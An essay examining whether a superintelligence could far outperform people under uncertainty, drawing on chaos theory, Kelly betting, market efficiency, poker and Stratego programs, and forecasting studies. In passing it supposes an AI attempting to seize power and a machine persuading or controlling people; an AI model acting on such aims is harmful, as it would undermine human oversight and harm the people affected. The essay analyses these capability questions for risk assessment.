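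A forecaster who knows only the averages has zero resolution, like Ann, who gave every incumbent 60%. Far enough beyond the horizon, no one can do better, so a superintelligence would tie with any person who knew the long-run frequencies. Werndl (2009), in *What are the new implications of chaos for unpredictability?*, argues that for predicting any event in a chaotic system, everything that happened long enough before it is approximately irrelevant.

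But the long-run frequencies may be hard to find. Heninger and Johnson point out that the averages of some chaotic systems drift unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into different patterns depending on how they start. In such cases, records of past behavior are a poor guide. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting averages and might find patterns that people have missed. Nobody knows how many such patterns there are, so we can't tell from chaos theory how large this advantage would be.

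### Plans that need no forecast

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied differently in the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay. He wrote that somebody with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans to solve their problems, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would choose plans that work without such predictions.

Suppose droughts come in half of all years and cost an unprepared farmer $40,000. She can avoid the loss by renting pumps for $10,000 a season. If she never rents them, she loses $20,000 a year on average. With a perfect forecast, she would rent them only in drought years and spend $5,000 a year on average. Without a forecast, she can rent them every year for $10,000. Good planning without foresight therefore saves her $10,000 a year, compared with the $15,000 that perfect foresight would save.

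If the pumps cost $20,000, renting them every year saves her nothing, and only a forecast would help. Byrnes's reply is therefore strongest where precautions are cheap. A cleverer agent might also invent a cheaper pump, which would make precautions worthwhile for more problems. But no precaution helps someone who has to bet on a single spin of a fair roulette wheel.

Byrnes also complained that the essay conflates the claim that superintelligence is not omniscient, which he accepts, with the claim that there is little room above human ability, which he rejects. His example is an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do working together at a hundred times human speed. It would be no better than anyone else at predicting the 30th bounce of a pinball, but it would far outperform humanity at many other things.

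Pinball supports Byrnes's point about planning. Heninger explains that professional players avoid the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. According to UBC's lecture slides *Pinball Wizardry* (2018), New York lifted a ban on pinball in 1976 after a player showed that it was a game of skill by calling his shots in advance.

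Heninger nevertheless concludes that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so skill has a ceiling. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter objects that this doesn't follow. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches, and it doesn't limit the score of a player who keeps the ball away from the disks. Another commenter quotes the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mostly because of fatigue. That claim is second-hand, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because Heninger's own account of how professionals play shows that a limit on prediction need not limit performance.

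In some tasks, however, no strategy can get around the limit. An example would be a game in which the player's only goal is to keep the ball bouncing between the three disks for as long as possible, without touching it after the launch.

### Steering with small corrections

A player who may touch the ball after launch can do much better. Suppose she has a camera that measures its path to within 0.01 mm and a device that can nudge it back on course. Without corrections, the error passes 1 cm after about four bounces. If she corrects the path after every bounce, the error grows from 0.01 mm to only 0.05 mm before she brings it back to 0.01 mm, and she can repeat this for as long as she likes without ever needing to forecast more than one bounce ahead.

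She still cannot make a long forecast, but she can replace it with a series of short ones if she makes corrections often enough. If she waits three bounces between corrections, the error reaches 1.25 mm, which is probably still manageable. If she waits five, it reaches about 3 cm and she loses the ball.

The physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke showed in 1990 how to control a chaotic system with very small corrections. Such a system keeps passing close to repeating orbits, but it soon drifts away because the orbits are unstable. A controller can wait until the system comes near one of these orbits and then slightly adjust a setting, such as a voltage, on each pass to keep it there. Small adjustments are effective because the system is so sensitive to small changes, which is also why long forecasts of it fail.

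Steering can also rely on speed instead of cleverness. The long comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems confine a hot, unstable plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. It argues that fast control, good prediction and strong interventions can partly substitute for one another. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos altogether. In The Latecomer's *Fifty years of chaos*, Yorke gives the example of water, which is chaotic as a gas but not as ice.

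Machines can already react far faster than people, so they may be able to control some systems that neither they nor people can forecast for long. For the question of superintelligence, this is probably the most damaging reply to the argument from chaos. But a controller needs continuous access to the system and the ability to intervene in the right place. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that a controller that loses contact with a chaotic system can no longer steer it. Other agents may also resist the controller, or choose at random so that nobody can anticipate what they will do.

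Human brains may be especially hard to control precisely. AI Impacts argues that complete control of a brain would require corrections more than once a second, some of them microscopic and at particular places inside the skull. If so, a machine that can only talk to people could not completely control them. It could still persuade them, as human salesmen do without predicting individual neurons.

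## What the theory of betting and competition says about small advantages

An agent that makes slightly better decisions than its rivals can finish far ahead if it makes enough decisions. Gamblers have a precise theory of how this works and when it fails.

### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are evenly matched and he can bet at even odds, so he either doubles his stake or loses it. If the wire never makes a mistake, he will bet all his money on each game and double it every time.

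Kelly then made the wire noisy, so that it names the right winner only with probability p. Betting everything would still maximize the gambler's average wealth, but only because of a tiny chance of a vast fortune. He would almost certainly be broke before long. In the long run he does better by staking a fixed fraction f of his wealth on each game. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the logarithm of his wealth grows per bet by an average of

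g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is largest when f = 2p − 1. With that stake, the growth rate is

g = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)),

and after N bets his wealth will typically be about e^(gN) times what he started with.

If a gambler betting at even odds gets tips that are right 54% of the time, he should stake 8% of his wealth on each game. His wealth then grows at a rate of about 0.0032 per bet, which multiplies it roughly 25-fold over 1,000 independent bets. If the tips are right 64% of the time, he should stake 28%. The growth rate rises to about 0.04, which multiplies his wealth about 53-fold over 100 bets.

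A wire that is wrong 46% of the time is only slightly better than a coin flip. If the gambler always gives the reported winner a 54% chance, his Brier score is 0.2484, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Hardly anyone would notice this 0.0016 difference in a forecasting contest, but it is enough to produce the 25-fold gain.

Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so an agent with half the edge needs about four times as many bets to make the same gain.

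Kelly also proved that g, with logarithms to base 2, equals the rate at which the wire carries information in Shannon's sense. The gambler's money grows only as fast as he learns things that the odds don't already reflect. Any gambler who knew only what the odds reflected, even a superintelligence, would have a growth rate of zero.

A trader can profit from a model that is less accurate than the market on average, if the model is right in some cases where the market is wrong. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that, other things equal, a trader's profits rise as the model's errors become less correlated with the market's.

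The 25-fold gain is a typical result, but about one gambler in nine with the 54% wire would end the 1,000 bets poorer than he began. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation of 700 independent bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Of 1,000 simulated gamblers who used Kelly's stakes, 870 finished ahead and 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but the unluckiest lost 98% of his. The economist Paul Samuelson had objected that no run of bets, however long, guarantees Kelly's gambler a good result, and Ziemba agrees on this point.

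### Long matches

In many contests, whoever is ahead at the end wins the whole prize, however small the lead. If a player has a 52% chance of winning each round, independent of the others, her chance of winning the match depends on its length.

| Rounds in the match | Chance that the better player wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | more than 99.9% |

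The average score over 1,001 rounds is about 521 to 480. If each round is worth a dollar, the players do almost equally well, since the better one wins only about $40. But if the winner of the match gets a monopoly or a throne, the better player will usually get it and the other will get nothing. Whether one player "far outperforms" the other therefore depends on how the contest rewards them.

### Branwen's argument about diminishing returns

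In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen answers people who expect diminishing returns to keep AI weak. One of them, the technologist Ramez Naam, points out that many interesting problems get steeply harder as they get bigger. On this view, even a much more powerful agent can solve only slightly bigger problems, so it will earn only slightly greater rewards, which will make little difference in the long run.

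Branwen disputes every step. For example, often only the exact solution to a problem is very hard to compute, and good approximations take much less computation. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, although finding the very shortest route is a hard problem.

Branwen argues that in a competition, performing slightly better than rivals can earn a large reward. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that cuts the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage, because profit margins in that business are only a few per cent of revenue.

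Small advantages can also multiply within a single project. Branwen suggests that a scientist's output may be something like motivation times intelligence times creativity, so that a small improvement in each gives a large improvement in the result. The same applies to a plan in which every step has to succeed. If a plan has ten steps, raising the chance of getting each one right from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing the plan from about 35% to 60%.

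Branwen's chess example is a less convincing case of a small edge. Based on their ratings, the program Komodo in 2016 would be expected to score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and Branwen calculates that it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. The calculation ignores draws, and 94% is already a very large advantage. A player who wins 52% of games would win a five-game match only about 54% of the time. The 94% score itself better illustrates how small advantages add up, because a program achieves it through slightly better choices over dozens of moves.

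Branwen also compares animals' neuron counts. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less ability than the one before, yet humans now control the planet. This is good evidence that extra ability can have enormous consequences even when returns diminish. But people also have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, so it is hard to say how small the decisive difference in ability was.

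Naam's argument is about the difficulty of computing solutions. Noise raises a separate problem, because a small advantage decides the outcome only if its effects accumulate faster than those of luck.

### Bets that fail together

Kelly's calculation assumes independent bets. If an investor's bets on a thousand companies all depend on whether interest rates rise, they are effectively one bet and give the investor only one chance to use an edge.

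Even weak correlation between bets can remove most of the benefit of making many of them. If every pair among 1,000 equal bets has a correlation of 0.1, their average result is about as variable as the average of ten independent bets, and adding thousands more would hardly reduce that variability. In the match of 1,001 rounds, the same correlation between rounds would cut the better player's chance of winning from 90% to about 55%.

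This weakens one advantage Branwen claims for AI, that software can run in millions of copies. The copies could make far more decisions than any group of people, but they would share blind spots, so they would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding bets with unrelated risks, but it could not stop interest rates from affecting a thousand companies at once.

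### Bets that come rarely or cannot grow

With the 54% wire, the gambler's wealth typically doubles about every 216 bets. That takes about seven months if he bets every day, but more than 860 years if he bets only on American presidential elections.

A large edge can be nearly useless if it seldom pays. Ziemba describes a lottery player who picks unpopular numbers and has an expected profit of 82.7% on each ticket. Most of that profit comes from a tiny chance of a top prize, so the Kelly stake is only $65 for every $10 million of wealth. The player would probably need millions of years to make a substantial gain.

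The gambler also has to be able to reinvest. Kelly mentions one whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. With the 54% wire, he would make about 8 cents a week on average, or $80 after 1,000 weeks, which is more than 19 years.

Some decisions happen only once. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. An AI's attempt to seize power might be a one-time decision, since failure could prevent it from trying again.

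### Staking too much

So far we have assumed that the gambler knows exactly how accurate his wire is. If he overestimates it, he will bet too much. The table shows what typically happens to $1,000 over 1,000 bets when the wire is right 54% of the time but he thinks the figure is different.

| What the gambler believes | Stake on each bet | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Right 52% of the time | 4% | $11,000 |
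| Right 54% of the time | 8% | $25,000 |
| Right 58% of the time | 16% | $950 |
| Right 60% of the time | 20% | $15 |

The last gambler has an advantage on every bet and still loses almost everything. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) works through a similar case, in which a player wins 53% of even-money bets. The best stake is 6% of the player's money, and a player who keeps staking more than about 12% will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

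After 100 trial bets, the standard error of the gambler's estimate is about 5 percentage points, so he could easily mistake a wire that is right 54% of the time for one that is right 60% of the time, or for a worthless one.

The usual remedy is to stake only a fraction of the amount Kelly's formula gives. At even odds, a gambler who believes his chance of winning is 58% but stakes half of Kelly's amount will stake 8% of his money. That is the full Kelly stake for someone who believes 54%, halfway between his estimate and the 50% implied by the odds. *Optimal Betting* (2025) cites a more general result linking fractional stakes to estimates that investors have deliberately made less extreme. Half the ideal stake still gives about three-quarters of the ideal growth rate.

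A well-calibrated superintelligence would probably avoid this kind of ruin more reliably than people do, but it would still have to grow more slowly wherever it was unsure of its edge.

### Markets fill up and rivals respond

A gambler who starts with $10,000 and whose wealth keeps growing at a rate of 0.0032 per bet would typically have about $90 billion after 5,000 bets, but he would run out of people to bet against long before that. If nobody will accept a bet of more than $1 million at even odds, his 8% stake reaches the limit when he has $12.5 million. From then on, he makes at most $80,000 per bet on average, so his wealth grows linearly instead of exponentially.

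In practice his odds would get worse well before that point. Kelly noted that repeated bets on an underpriced outcome drive its odds down, and thought the same probably happens in the stock market.

Ziemba faced both a market's limited size and the threat of richer rivals. For years he traded on the tendency of small companies' shares to beat those of large companies around the turn of the year. By the end, his trades made up 7% of the volume in one of the futures contracts he used. He stopped partly because the volume was shrinking and he might have had trouble closing his positions. He had also taught the trade to a group at Morgan Stanley, and he thought it too dangerous to compete with them because they had so much more money.

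A rival who can't copy a better player may still be able to cancel her advantage. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If the weaker player realizes after 100 rounds that his opponent has found a pattern in his choices, he can toss his coin for the remaining 901 rounds. No opponent, however intelligent, can then win more than half of those rounds on average. The better player's chance of winning the match drops from 90% to about 55%. A weaker chess player can't protect himself this way, because random moves lose quickly. Poker falls between the two games, and experiments with it give a better idea of how much of an advantage a skilled player keeps against a careful opponent.

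The most capable rivals of a leading AI may be other AIs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) presents a model in which extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements, so systems with modest budgets approach the performance of the best ones. If the model is right, a leader's edge over other AIs could shrink even while all of them pull further ahead of people. But Branwen's argument applies here too, because a narrow lead can still win a long contest.

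### Why prices cannot contain all information

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) works out how much of an edge a competitive market must leave for people who do research. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, traders who paid for research would do no better than those who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and somebody could profit by starting. Prices therefore cannot settle at a level that reveals all information when that information is costly.

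In their model, the return on a risky asset is the sum of two parts. Any trader can learn the first part by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn the second. Traders who don't pay try to infer the first part from the price, but they can do so only roughly because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. Traders keep switching between paying and not paying until both groups do equally well after costs.

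As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the knowable variation that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If n is 1 and ac is 0.1, the price leaves out about 22% of what traders could know. If research becomes ten times cheaper, so that ac is 0.01, it leaves out only about 2%.

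In this model, more noise does not change this share, so a noisier market need not be further from what is knowable. Extra random variation in supply makes the price harder to read, but it also makes research more profitable, and just enough additional traders start doing research to cancel the effect.

How much an AI gains from very cheap information depends on who else has it. If everyone can use similar systems, prices will reveal nearly all that those systems can find out, leaving little profit for any of them. Grossman and Stiglitz add that such a market has almost no trade, because everyone holds nearly the same beliefs. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) likewise hypothesizes that cheap AI models will force traders to meet higher standards of efficiency.

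If only one agent can get information cheaply, prices will still be only as accurate as its rivals' research costs allow. Grossman and Stiglitz don't model this case, because they give all traders the same cost, but their reasoning can be extended to it. Informed traders gain just enough from their information to cover what they spend on research. A newcomer that got the same information for free, and was too small to move the price, would keep that gain as profit. If it traded heavily, its orders would move the price and reveal some of what it knew.

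The newcomer could earn much more if it learned things that no rival could learn at any price. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that part of the return is unknowable, and their model doesn't show whether that part would be smaller for a superintelligence than for people. The trading records of the best human investors are some evidence of how much others have missed.

### Where small advantages should compound

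Small advantages are most likely to compound when an agent makes many roughly independent decisions, learns the results quickly and can reinvest its gains. Examples include an online shop that sets the prices of 50,000 products every day and a trader who makes thousands of small trades that last a few seconds. In work like this, a machine only slightly better than people could soon be far ahead, at least until it used up the available profit or its rivals caught up.

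Unlike the shop's decisions, wars, mergers and constitutional changes are few, large and slow, and a single misjudgment can spoil every part of one at once. An agent can sometimes make such a decision more like the shop's, for example by trying a policy in 50 towns before adopting it nationally. Many large undertakings also contain thousands of smaller decisions about supplies, staff and schedules, where a slight advantage could accumulate even if nobody can forecast the overall outcome.

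A better adviser is still worth having for large decisions. If a leader has to decide about war three times in a career, an adviser who raises the chance of the right decision from 60% to 70% increases the average number of right decisions from 1.8 to 2.1. That could save more lives than any trading profit, but after three decisions nobody could reliably tell whether the adviser was skilled or lucky.

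## Experiments with games of luck and hidden information

No player, however intelligent, can predict the next card from a well-shuffled deck better than the odds allow, but poker programs have beaten some of the world's best professionals by wide margins. Games like poker are the clearest test of how far machines can outperform people under uncertainty, because the rules fix how much is chance and the game can be repeated enough times for luck to average out.

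Chess is a poor test of performance under uncertainty, since both players see the whole board and nothing happens at random. Backgammon adds dice but has no hidden information. Stratego, a board wargame, has no dice, but each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. Poker has both chance and hidden cards.

Players in games with hidden information benefit from being unpredictable. If a poker player never bluffs, her opponents will fold whenever she bets, and if she always bluffs, they will call. Game programs therefore usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in each seat. Tossing a coin to choose heads or tails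 in matching pennies is a simple example, though it also prevents the player from winning on average. In poker, an equilibrium strategy makes money when opponents play badly, so a program can beat people without predicting them individually.

### Libratus against four professionals

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the game. In this form of poker, each player gets two private cards, shared cards appear over several rounds of betting, and a player may bet all her chips at any time. The professionals competed for shares of a $200,000 prize pool.

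Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report that Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is a forced bet, worth $100 in this match, so Libratus won less than $15 per hand on average. Each player started every hand with $20,000. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's total lead as $1,766,250 in chips.

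The margin is larger than it sounds. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because he would give up the big blind in half the hands and the small blind, which is half as large, in the rest. The four professionals lost about a fifth as much, so they played well below the best possible level.

Even so, luck mostly decides any single hand. Brown and Sandholm's reported statistical significance implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand, almost a hundred times the average win. The table shows the chance that a player with Libratus's advantage would be ahead after various numbers of hands. The last column shows the same chance for an advantage of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which a later program achieved in six-player poker, assuming a standard deviation of 10 big blinds.

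| Hands played | Ahead with an edge of 147 thousandths | Ahead with an edge of 48 thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 68% |
| 120,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

Each professional played about 1,500 hands a day. At that rate, he would still finish ahead of a much better opponent about one day in three. According to TribLive (2017), the humans never led the match but came close on the sixth day.

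Brown and Sandholm calculate that luck alone would produce a result this good about 0.02% of the time. That figure assumes the hands were independent, which was not quite true because both sides adapted during the match. Each night Libratus computed better responses to some of the bet sizes the professionals had used most. It mostly did not try to exploit their individual habits, because a player who does so becomes easier to exploit.

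### Removing luck from the results

Two years earlier, four professionals had beaten another program, Claudico, by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands, which poker players consider a huge margin. But in *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) point out that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance after 80,000 hands, and they devised a way to learn more from each hand.

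The basic idea is to subtract identifiable luck. Suppose a program is dealt a pair of aces, and we roughly estimate that aces are worth five big blinds more than an average hand. The method subtracts five big blinds from the program's result, and it adds something back when the program gets poor cards. Because the probability of every deal is known, these corrections average zero over all possible deals, even if the estimate is wrong. A bad estimate removes less noise, but it does not bias the result toward either player.

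AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. This works because the program's designers know how likely it was to make each choice. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the program could have held while betting as it did. In a test on a million hands, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 13 big blinds per hand to about 4. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so researchers could reach the same confidence with a tenth as many.

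*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the six-player poker program Pluribus among the landmark uses of AIVAT. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five professionals from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After the AIVAT corrections, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Facebook AI estimates that it would have won about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar.

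If Pluribus had had no advantage, it would have done at least this well about 3% of the time. Its true advantage could plausibly have been anywhere from about zero to nearly 100 thousandths. Assuming the standard deviation in the table, the experiment would have needed about 160,000 hands to be equally precise without AIVAT.

In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. One of the professionals, Chris Ferguson, lost by too little to rule out bad luck. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

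Pluribus learned only by playing against copies of itself, so its strategy is an independent check on what human players believe. Its play supported their view that matching the big blind at the start of a hand, instead of raising or folding, is usually a mistake. But it made "donk bets", in which a player who has just called a bet opens the next round by betting, far more often than human players do. Professionals had traditionally considered such bets a mistake. They had apparently learned some of the best strategy from long experience but drawn the wrong conclusions about other parts.

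### Backgammon and Stratego

Backgammon players can measure skill without waiting for luck to even out. After a game, a program estimates the average result of each move a player could have made, across all possible future dice rolls. If the best move was worth 0.10 points and she chose one worth 0.06, her error was 0.04, even if she then rolled well and won. Her error rate is her average error per decision.

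Brown and Sandholm count backgammon among the games in which programs are superhuman. However, the best players have trained with such programs for decades and are widely thought to have very low error rates when a program evaluates their moves. People may therefore have come close to the best possible play in backgammon, though with help from machines. The error rates cannot confirm this, because they treat the program's own misjudgments as correct.

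Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. A hold'em player can be dealt 1,326 different pairs of private cards, while Stratego pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, which won 84% of its games against expert players on the Gravon website and ranked among the site's top three. The Decoder reports that the record was 42 wins in 50 games, so chance alone could have moved the figure by about ten percentage points either way. Google DeepMind (2022) notes that an unexploitable player would win at least 50% of the time, even against another such player.

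DeepNash was still not as good as the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, Ataraxos, that reached that level. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

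Ataraxos won 85% of the available points against Niemeijer, counting a draw as half a win, which shows that the best human Stratego players were not close to the best possible play. Before the match, it would have been reasonable to think they were, because they were so evenly matched. A three-time runner-up at the world championship told Sokota and colleagues that margins at the top are very small because players have to take risks. Experts in fields such as politics or investment could also be far from the best possible performance, although their similar records are sometimes taken as a sign that nobody could do much better.

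Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The same techniques worked in other games with hidden information. In Barrage Stratego, a riskier version with eight pieces a side, a program built with them won all four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. A second program built with them set a record for programs at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

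### Do machines win only because they are fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They think that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed is irrelevant to most real-world tasks. For the few tasks that require superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people can build narrow automated tools and keep control of the overall system. They also expect irreducible error to keep machines from far outperforming people on other tasks.

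Poker and Stratego are awkward cases for this argument. Both involve a great deal of uncertainty that no player can remove, but the professionals also made mistakes that could be reduced. Machines won clearly by inferring more accurately what their opponents might hold and choosing better how often to bluff.

But the machines relied heavily on speed to achieve this. When Libratus used only the strategy it had computed in advance, it lost to an earlier program by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (margin of error 15). When it also calculated a more detailed strategy for each situation as it arose, it won by 63 thousandths (margin of error 28). Ataraxos played 163 million training games against itself, which would take a person about 3,100 years at one game every ten minutes without sleep.

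DeepNash is a partial exception. It beat most of the experts it faced without searching ahead to choose its moves, which shows that a machine can do well without fast calculation during play. But it too had learned from an enormous number of games, so its results don't show that a machine can do well without fast practice.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. Quick reactions may account for some of that advantage, so this result is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than the results from Stratego, where Niemeijer could stop and think.

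The machines used fast calculation to acquire good judgment, so the two are not really alternatives. If machines can do the same in forecasting or strategy, people get little protection from being outperformed just because those tasks don't require quick answers. Whether they can depends largely on whether they can practise those tasks.

### What the games leave out

Ataraxos could practise because a simulator reproduces Stratego exactly and can update millions of board positions a second. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems with "fast, accurate simulators". Nobody has such a simulator for a war or an election. A machine trained on a million simulated wars would learn to win in the simulation, and any errors in it could make the machine's strategy fail in a real war.

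Practice in the real world is slower and more dangerous than in games. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing itself. Cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because developers could not put unsafe cars on the roads. A superintelligence might learn more from each mile or each past war than current systems do. The game results don't test this, since the programs had almost unlimited practice and needed far more of it than people do.

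The theory behind these programs is also strongest for two players with opposed interests. With three or more players, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a point from a different arrangement, they may end up close together. Pluribus won at a six-player table without a theoretical guarantee, which is some evidence that machines can do well without one. But its opponents could not form an alliance against it, as countries or companies might against a dangerous rival.

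People may also catch up once they have studied a machine. Programs beat top human players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat them with more experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium strategy. Pluribus's steady results over 12 days suggest that the professionals found no comparable weakness in it, and Niemeijer doesn't seem to have found one in Ataraxos. A machine trained on an inaccurate model of the world would probably have more weaknesses for opponents to find.

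Finally, the rules of a game define everything that can happen in it. Outside games, a person who is losing to a machine may be able to refuse to play, call for help or cut off its power. The machine may also find and use options that people have overlooked.

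## Studies of human forecasting and of how much is predictable

Researchers have compared human forecasters with one another and with simple formulas, and in a few cases have let the same events unfold several times to see how much the results differ. They have relied on these methods because political forecasters cannot practise on a simulator, as Stratego programs do, and until recently no machine forecast politics well enough to serve as a benchmark for people.

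### What good forecasters do differently

Philip Tetlock's first large study of expert forecasting ran for almost 20 years. As Collins describes it in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and Tetlock waited to see which one happened.

The experts struggled to outperform both well-informed people from other fields and a formula that extended past frequencies of events such as changes of leader. But their forecasts were better than random guesses, and some experts were better than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, therefore reject the common summary that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In his 2005 book on the study, Tetlock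 reported that experts who drew on many ideas tended to beat those who explained everything with one big idea.

Tetlock next looked for ways to make forecasters better. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, which he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with a team of thousands of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. One question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to take a short course in probability and others to work in teams. At the end of each year, they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and invited them to work together.

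*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the groups' forecasts 30 days before each question's outcome was known. Untrained volunteers working alone had a Brier score of 0.19, trained teams 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08. About a fifth of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, so giving every change a 20% chance would have scored 0.16. The untrained volunteers did worse than that, though they could not have known the 20% figure in advance.

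### How much of the gain comes from less noise

How much a forecaster could gain from better thinking depends on how noisy her forecasts are. Satopää and colleagues estimated this for real forecasters by splitting their errors into three parts.

Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Knowing nothing else, she should say 25%. If she learns the first toss landed heads and moves to 50%, the change reflects information. If she wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, and her error is bias. If she changes her forecast after hearing about an unrelated toss, the change is noise.

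Satopää and colleagues model forecasts of real events by imagining a pool of all past and future signals that bear on the outcome. A forecaster picks up some of these signals, misses others and mixes in irrelevant ones. They used thousands of forecasts to estimate one figure for each of these parts for each group of forecasters.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is none) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
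| Information (1 is omniscience) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 is none) | 1.02 | 0.28 |

Bias, noise and information interact, so the benefit of removing noise depends on how much bias remains. Satopää and colleagues therefore changed the three in all six possible orders and averaged the results. Less noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals, less bias for about a third and more information for about a sixth. Noise reduction was also the largest part of the benefit from both training and teamwork, even though the researchers had designed the training to reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to unusually clever readings of the news.

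The same estimates imply that a superforecaster's Brier score would fall by a little over a fifth if she lost all remaining bias and noise but learned nothing new, a case that Satopää and colleagues did not address. Any further improvement would have to come from more information. The figure is rough because the model fits the actual scores loosely. With the published estimates, it implies a score of about 0.13 for superforecasters, who scored 0.08. What the model counts as noise may also include patterns in people's thinking that it cannot represent.

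People can remove much of this noise without a machine by combining their forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging many people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and add information. A superintelligence whose only advantage was freedom from noise would therefore have a smaller lead over a good team than over a lone expert.

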